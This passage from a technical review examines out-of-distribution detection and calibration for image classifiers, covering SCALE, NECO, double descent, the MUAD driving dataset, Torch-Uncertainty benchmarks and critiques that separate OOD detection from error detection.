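*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Franchi co-authored and which was presented at ICLR in 2024, describes a method called SCALE. SCALE multiplies an image's feature vector by $e^r$ before the last layer, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest 15%. If the features add up to 100 and the largest 15% add up to 50, r is 2 and the factor is 7.4. If the largest 15% add up to 80, the factor is 3.5. Known images tend to have a higher r, so scaling widens the gap between known and unknown images in the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. An earlier method, ASH, used the same factor but also set the smaller features to zero, and Xu and colleagues showed that this pruning harms detection. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SCALE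 had an AUROC of 81.4% for OOD classes similar to the known ones, compared with 79.6% for ASH. For dissimilar classes, both methods had an AUROC of about 96.5%. Accuracy stayed at 76.2% with SCALE but fell to 75.5% with ASH. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides every image's logits by the same number, reached only 77.1% on the similar classes, which suggests that SCALE's benefit comes from giving each image its own factor.

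### Double descent in detection

NECO and SCALE are applied to an existing network. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) studied how the network's size affects detection. Franchi is again the last author of the study, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

In double descent, error on new images first falls as networks get larger, then rises, and then falls again. Error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the network has barely enough parameters to reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Few solutions fit the labels at this size, and they may be erratic. A much larger network has many solutions that fit, and training tends to find a smoother one.

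Ben Ammar and colleagues first analysed a linear classifier with two classes and Gaussian inputs. It has p parameters and learns from n examples by least squares. They compared it with an ideal classifier that is confident on known inputs and gives OOD inputs a probability of 0.5. The OOD risk is the average squared difference between the two on known inputs plus the same average on OOD inputs. According to their theorem, this risk lies between two constant multiples of an expression in which the noise in the training data is multiplied by

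$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p \le n-2, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p \ge n+2$$

Between these ranges the expression is infinite. For n = 100, the factor is about 1 at p = 50, rises to 98 at p = 98, and falls back to about 1 at p = 200.

The risk, as defined, can't be infinite, because the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the risk can't exceed 2. An infinite value makes more sense for the logits, which are unbounded. The risk is also a different quantity from AUROC. The theory is therefore a reason to look for a peak near p = n, but experiments are needed to determine whether real detectors have one.

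Ben Ammar and colleagues experimented with a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18, a ViT and a Swin transformer. They kept each architecture's depth fixed and varied its width, meaning the number of channels or hidden units per layer, from 1 to 128. They gave 20% of the training images a wrong label, which makes double descent easier to see, and tested on clean data. They trained the convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs and ran every experiment with five random seeds. Detectors that use logits, alone or with features, showed double descent on all four architectures, but those that use only features sometimes did not.

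Even when there is a second descent, the largest network may not be the best detector. The table compares a small network from below the threshold with the widest one, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each arrow runs from the small network's AUROC to the widest one's, in percent. SUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network | MCP, SUN | Largest logit, SUN | NECO, SUN | NECO, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
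| CNN | 76.1 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 60.1 | 70.4 → 64.2 | 72.4 → 70.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.2 → 75.8 | 70.6 → 72.5 | 70.4 → 75.6 | 69.9 → 75.3 |
| Swin | 58.8 → 67.9 | 59.9 → 70.8 | 64.3 → 73.3 | 62.6 → 68.1 |
| ViT | 66.3 → 64.9 | 66.1 → 70.3 | 67.6 → 75.9 | 66.3 → 67.4 |

Widening the ResNet-18 and the Swin transformer improved results with every detector, but widening the CNN lowered the largest-logit detector's AUROC by 13 points. The highest AUROC on SUN, 76.1%, came from the oldest detector on the small CNN, though several wide networks were within a point. All these values are low for CIFAR-10, probably because of the wrong labels. In the NECO experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on clean labels reached 86.6% on CIFAR-100 images.

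### Choosing a size by collapse

To predict which size will detect better, Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed comparing how far each network has collapsed. The measure is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance between class means, and $^{+}$ the pseudoinverse. It is roughly the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so lower values mean tighter classes. They divide the small network's NC1 by the large network's. A ratio above 1 means that the large network has collapsed further and should detect better.

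The ratio was 0.88 for the CNN, 1.96 for the ResNet-18, 1.70 for Swin and 2.32 for the ViT. The full results cover seven detectors and three OOD datasets, or 21 comparisons per architecture. As width increased, AUROC fell in 20 of the CNN's comparisons. It rose in all 21 for both the ResNet-18 and Swin, and in 18 for the ViT. The ratio therefore gives the right direction in 80 of the 84 comparisons.

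That evidence is limited because it comes from only four ratios. For three of the architectures, choosing a network size by accuracy gives the same result as choosing by the ratio. The exception is the ViT, whose accuracy fell by about 11% in relative terms as it grew, while most detectors improved. The three ViT results that did not improve were all for MCP. The ratio can be computed without OOD images, but only after training both networks.

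### Independent tests

Other groups have found support for the geometry behind NECO. In *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with a high softmax temperature (a number that divides the logits) brought the OOD mean closer to a right angle with the class means, and NECO's detection improved significantly. But networks that were better at detecting OOD data generalised to it less well. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the same inverse relationship. A plausible reason is that a collapsed feature vector contains little information besides the class, so it is less useful for a new task.

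Tight features alone don't ensure good detection. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, one modern training recipe for a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% and compressed the features, but average AUROC fell from 89.1% to 74.3%. They measured the overall spread of the features rather than the spread within classes, so this isn't a direct test of neural collapse. *BootOOD* (2025), which presents a rival method, objects that NECO and similar detectors rely on a strong angular separation between known and unknown inputs. The results for CIFAR-100 networks that had to reject CIFAR-10 images fit that objection well.

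Findings also differ on which networks collapse more. Ben Ammar and colleagues found lower collapse measures, which indicate more collapse, in their ViT than in their ResNet-18. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found weaker collapse in a fine-tuned ViT than in VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch. Both findings may be right, since the architectures and training differ, but it isn't safe to assume that transformers generally collapse more. On VGG-13, detectors that use class means, neighbouring features or decision boundaries did best on very unfamiliar images. On the ViT, the best detectors were one based on gradients and one based on how well a nonlinear form of principal component analysis reconstructs the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier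 also tested NECO but do not name it among the best on either network.

A detector's rank depends heavily on the network it is used with. Krumpl and colleagues, who tested SCALE but not NECO, found that the choice of detector explained 7% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of network 10%, and the pairing of the two 21%.

NECO still does well in some recent comparisons, and *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) adapts it to anomaly segmentation. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors, including NECO and SCALE, on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the most accurate network, a large transformer called EVA02-L, NECO had the lowest FPR95 on two of fifteen OOD datasets, with 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 30.0% on the easier part of the SSB benchmark. SCALE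 had the lowest FPR95 on none of the datasets, while eight went to variants of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the class means relative to the spread of the training features.

One of the fifteen datasets was new. It contains 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. Because these images were once mistaken for members of a known class, they are unusually hard to reject. NECO was not the best detector on them for any of the eight networks. The best combination of network and detector, a Mahalanobis variant on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, still had an FPR95 of 64.4% on them.

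## Measuring detection and calibration separately, 2022 to 2025

NECO's final score is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated against how often the network is right. OVNNI's score can be read as a probability, but its published expected calibration error (ECE) was probably calculated on known and unknown images together. Franchi and his co-authors have built a dataset and a software library that can be used to test calibration and detection separately.

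### Weather and unknown objects in MUAD

*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving, a dataset of 10,413 synthetic street scenes. The paper links aleatoric uncertainty to rain, snow and fog, and epistemic uncertainty to objects the network never learned. The 3,420 training and 492 validation images all show normal weather and exclude nine classes: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and garbage bags. The 6,501 test images fall into seven subsets.

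| Test subset | Images | Bad weather | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 551 | none | no |
| Overhead sun | 102 | none | no |
| OOD | 1,668 | none | yes |
| Low adversity | 605 | medium | no |
| High adversity | 602 | heavy | no |
| Low adversity with OOD | 1,552 | medium | yes |
| High adversity with OOD | 1,421 | heavy | yes |

Real photographs rarely allow this separation, because a photographer cannot add fog to a scene and keep everything else the same. The MUAD renderer simulates the light that reaches the camera sensor, including the effect of individual raindrops, but the researchers chose the weather's intensity by eye.

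Some of the uncertainty in bad weather is also epistemic, because rainy training images could reduce it.

The first experiments used DeepLabV3+, a convolutional segmentation network, with MCP as the confidence score. ECE rose from 1.4% on the normal subset to 32.4% in medium weather and 45.7% in heavy weather, most likely because accuracy fell much further than confidence. AUROC for unknown objects fell from 86.2% in clear weather to 63.5% in medium weather and 60.2% in heavy weather. Rain probably lowers the network's confidence on ordinary road and cars, which makes them harder to distinguish from unknown objects such as a moose. A Deep Ensemble did slightly better than the single network in clear weather, with an AUROC of 87.1%. In medium weather it reached only 65.4%, compared with 75.1% for MC Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network at test time and averages several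 predictions.

Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results*, describe a competition on MUAD that Franchi helped organise. Teams submitted a map of predicted classes and a map of confidence for each test image, and the organisers ranked the entries by AUROC. The winning entry reached 95.2%, against 73.4% for the organisers' baseline, but has no ECE because its confidence values were not normalised. The ninth-placed entry had the best ECE, 5.3%. The winners noticed that longer training improved segmentation but lowered AUROC, so they trained networks differently for the two maps. They also trained on simulated rain and snow, as did the runners-up.

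### Separate scores in Torch-Uncertainty

Torch-Uncertainty, which Lafage and colleagues presented in 2025, is a library for training and testing networks with uncertainty estimates. For classification and segmentation, it reports calibration, OOD detection and selective classification separately. In selective classification, a network can withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it gives a prediction, and risk is the error rate among those predictions. If a classifier gives predictions for the 80 images out of 100 on which it is most confident and gets four wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%. One of the library's measures is the largest coverage that keeps risk below 5%.

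A model that does well on selective classification may still have a poor ECE or be poor at OOD detection. The best point to stop training also differs between measures, so the library can save a separate copy of the network for each.

TorchUncertainty computes ECE on known inputs only. For segmentation, its *Source code for torch_uncertainty.routines.segmentation* uses the ordinary test images, drops pixels of unknown classes and takes a random 1% of the rest. AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 compare known with unknown pixels in a separate set of images. On MUAD, ECE therefore comes from the 551 normal images and the detection measures from the 1,668 OOD images. For classification, TorchUncertainty's *Evaluating Models* likewise specifies the in-distribution test set for ECE. It is therefore clear which images entered the ECE, unlike with OVNNI.

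The segmentation benchmark leaves out MUAD's bad-weather subsets, and the library does not yet support tests of distribution shift for segmentation. The results below therefore come from clear weather, where detection was easiest in the 2022 experiments.

### A Deep Ensemble on MUAD

Lafage and colleagues trained UNet, a common segmentation network, and compared it with MC Dropout and five kinds of ensemble with four members each. Packed-Ensembles fit their members into one network. MIMO trains one network to process several images at once, and in BatchEnsemble and Masksembles the members share most of their weights. The table lists the methods from best to worst ECE. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs. mIoU is the mean intersection over union.

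| Method | mIoU | ECE | Coverage at 5% risk | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO | 70.95 | 0.44 | 95.82 | 80.09 | 59.28 |
| Single UNet | 71.55 | 0.51 | 96.84 | 81.34 | 57.20 |
| MC Dropout | 68.80 | 1.52 | 94.32 | 83.16 | 49.32 |
| Deep Ensemble | 74.93 | 1.58 | 98.53 | 84.03 | 51.40 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.87 | 1.91 | 97.02 | 82.56 | 52.97 |
| Masksembles | 67.62 | 2.08 | 94.99 | 83.28 | 48.42 |
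| BatchEnsemble | 64.88 | 2.73 | 92.78 | 83.36 | 48.00 |

The Deep Ensemble beats the single UNet at segmentation, at rejecting its own errors and at out-of-distribution detection (AUROC 84.03% against 81.34%), but it is less well calibrated (ECE 1.58% against 0.51%). Of the seven methods tested, the best calibrated is the worst detector and the second-best calibrated is the second worst. BatchEnsemble has the best FPR95 but the worst ECE and the worst segmentation. These results cover seven methods on one dataset, so they do not establish a general conflict between calibration and detection.

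None of the methods detects unknown pixels well enough for use in a car. The library treats unknown pixels as the positive class, so the Deep Ensemble's FPR95 of 51.40% means that catching 95% of the unknown pixels would also flag about half of the known ones.

Lafage and colleagues attribute the ensemble's poorer calibration to data augmentation, the random cropping, rescaling and recolouring of training images. The explanation is plausible, though they do not report a run without augmentation to test it. An ensemble's confidence is the highest value of its averaged prediction, which cannot exceed the average of its members' confidences. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already well calibrated. Augmentation can reduce the members' overconfidence,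 which makes the second outcome more likely.

The published MUAD figures fit this account. The single UNet labels 93.6% of pixels correctly, and its ECE of 0.51% means its average confidence is at most about 94.1%. An ensemble of such networks can't have a higher average confidence, yet the Deep Ensemble labels 94.3% of pixels correctly. In the 2022 experiments with DeepLabV3+, however, the Deep Ensemble was slightly better calibrated than the single network, with an ECE of 1.3% against 1.4% on MUAD's normal subset.

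### Temperature scaling on ImageNet

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct confidence that is too high or too low. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

An engineer chooses T using held-out images from known classes so that confidence matches accuracy better. The animal network gave the car logits of 0.5, 3.0 and −0.5, which make the probability of "dog" 0.90 at T = 1, 0.68 at T = 2 and 0.99 at T = 0.5. Changing T doesn't change which logit is largest, so a single network's predicted class and accuracy stay the same.

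Lafage and colleagues applied it to ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and to a Deep Ensemble of three such networks. Near OOD images resemble ImageNet's classes, while far OOD images are clearly unlike them.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE, as printed | AUROC, far OOD (%) | AUROC, near OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 80.67 | 0.01 | 90.75 | 77.96 |
| Single, scaled | 80.67 | 0.01 | 90.44 | 77.72 |
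| Ensemble | 82.19 | 0.03 | 92.05 | 78.76 |
| Ensemble, scaled | 82.19 | 0.01 | 91.18 | 77.99 |

The ECE values are almost certainly fractions, although the paper labels the column as a percentage and its text gives the scaled ensemble's ECE as 0.01%. The test set has about 49,500 images, which the library sorts into 15 bins by default. If each bin held 3,300 images, chance alone would typically shift its measured accuracy by about half a percentage point, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE far above 0.01%. If the values are fractions, scaling reduced the ensemble's ECE from about 3% to about 1%.

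Scaling also lowered the ensemble's AUROC on far OOD images from 92.05% to 91.18% and raised FPR95 from 33.1% to 35.7%. Detection scores can shift in this way because changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence, as well as the confidence values themselves. For example, if one image has logits of 2, 1 and −10 and another has 2, 0.5 and 0.5, their MCPs are 0.73 and 0.69 at T = 1 but 0.88 and 0.91 at T = 0.5, which reverses their order.

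The loss is small, and the scaled ensemble still detects far OOD images better than the single network does. Selective classification improved very slightly, with coverage at 5% risk rising from 67.6% to 67.9%, so scaling helped the ensemble reject its errors but hurt its detection of unknown images. Scaling does not always harm detection. Yu and colleagues report that when one team in the 2023 challenge applied it to an ensemble with dropout, ECE fell from 10.9% to 10.1% and AUROC rose from 82.0% to 82.2%. When calibration and detection do conflict, an engineer can show users the scaled confidence and run the detector on the unscaled one.

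### Ambiguous images and overlapping features

Scoring detection and calibration separately doesn't help if the detector measures the wrong thing, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue it does in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which known class an image belongs to, not whether it belongs to any of them. They tried to separate OOD images from ImageNet photographs that show several classes at once, which are in-distribution but ambiguous. Logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures, which were unknown to them, as on known images, and detection was close to guessing.

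This objection applies to MCP and therefore to the default detector in Torch-Uncertainty. MUAD's results support it, since bad weather made unknown objects much harder to detect. The objection also applies to OVNNI, through the AVA network. If a photo shows a cat and a dog, the AVA network may give each class 0.5. Even if both OVA networks give 0.9, the product is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 flags a familiar scene as unknown. The OVA networks alone could in principle distinguish this photo from one of a car, for which they should all give low values, but multiplying by the AVA probability removes much of the difference.

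One partial reply is that the library offers mutual information as a detection score for ensembles, and this score is low when all members agree that an image is ambiguous. Li and colleagues object that the score measures uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks with more training data on known objects even though unknown objects remain just as unknown. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse with more training data until it approached that of an ordinary network.

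Their argument against feature-based scores is relevant to NECO. A network only needs features that separate its known classes, and these may not separate a known class from an unknown one. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%. NECO measures how much of a feature vector lies in the principal directions instead of its distance from a class mean, but it would also miss a dog with a cat's features. NECO's weak result at detecting CIFAR-10 images with networks trained on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this.

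Li and colleagues also found that keeping only the most useful principal components raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The best components depended on the OOD dataset, and those that suited one dataset worsened detection on others. NECO was also tuned to each OOD dataset, so its results may benefit from some of the same advantage, although they change little once the number of directions is large enough. NECO computed its directions from known images alone, whereas Li and colleagues used known and OOD images together.

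NECO also uses the largest logit, but this doesn't remove the problem, because two images with the same features also have the same logits. In the tests by Li and colleagues, scores that combine features and logits did not consistently beat simpler ones.

Li and colleagues call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". That seems too strong for far OOD images, where an AUROC of 92% is useful even if the score was never designed to measure unfamiliarity. The criticism is more convincing for near OOD images, on which none of the ViT-B/16 networks that Lafage and colleagues tested reached 79%. Their experiments also support a doubt that Franchi and his co-authors raised in 2020 about adding a "something else" class. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

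### Catching wrong predictions

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should aim to reject wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs. They simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 datasets with two networks each. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on known images. When the OOD images were only blurred or brightened, the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

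The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose a classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 known images. If 10,000 unknown images are added, each counting as an error, a perfect OOD detector misses 500 of 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With only 100 unknown images, it misses 500 of 600, or 83%. A car mostly encounters known classes, so the objection is probably stronger on the road than in these experiments. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision systems for landing aircraft, makes the same distinction between unfamiliar inputs and inputs that a model handles badly.

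Part of the objection does not apply to new classes. A network that has no class for a boar must be wrong about it, so rejecting the boar never discards a correct answer. This holds for the OOD tests of both OVNNI and NECO, but their detection AUROC does not measure how many mistakes on known classes get through. The OVNNI paper had already partly addressed this criticism by also reporting how well the score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, with OOD images counted as incorrect. Torch-Uncertainty also measures how well errors are rejected, but only on known inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on known and unknown inputs together, which Torch-Uncertainty's separate scores do not do.

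Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found that the same detectors are often not the best at both goals, so it matters more which goal researchers choose. The two Oxford researchers trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with these artefacts as OOD data. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18.

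| Score | Skin, detecting artefacts | Skin, detecting errors | Breast, detecting artefacts | Breast, detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |

The feature-based score was much better at finding artefacts, but slightly worse at finding errors on the skin images and clearly worse on the ultrasound images. Artefacts sometimes raised the network's confidence, which helps explain why MCP missed them. The images with artefacts show familiar classes with something added, so the results may not carry over to unknown objects, but they do suggest that NECO's detection results are weak evidence that it would catch ordinary errors.

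Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score, one after the other. In their test, a prediction had to pass a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance and then another on MCP. The remaining predictions were more accurate and included fewer images with artefacts, but the system rejected more images overall. NECO also combines features with logits, but it multiplies a ratio computed from the features by the largest logit, so a high logit can make up for unfamiliar features. An image of a car with a ratio of 0.6 and a largest logit of 20 scores 12, the same as an image of a dog with a ratio of 1 and a largest logit of 12. With two separate thresholds, the detector could reject the car image for its low ratio.
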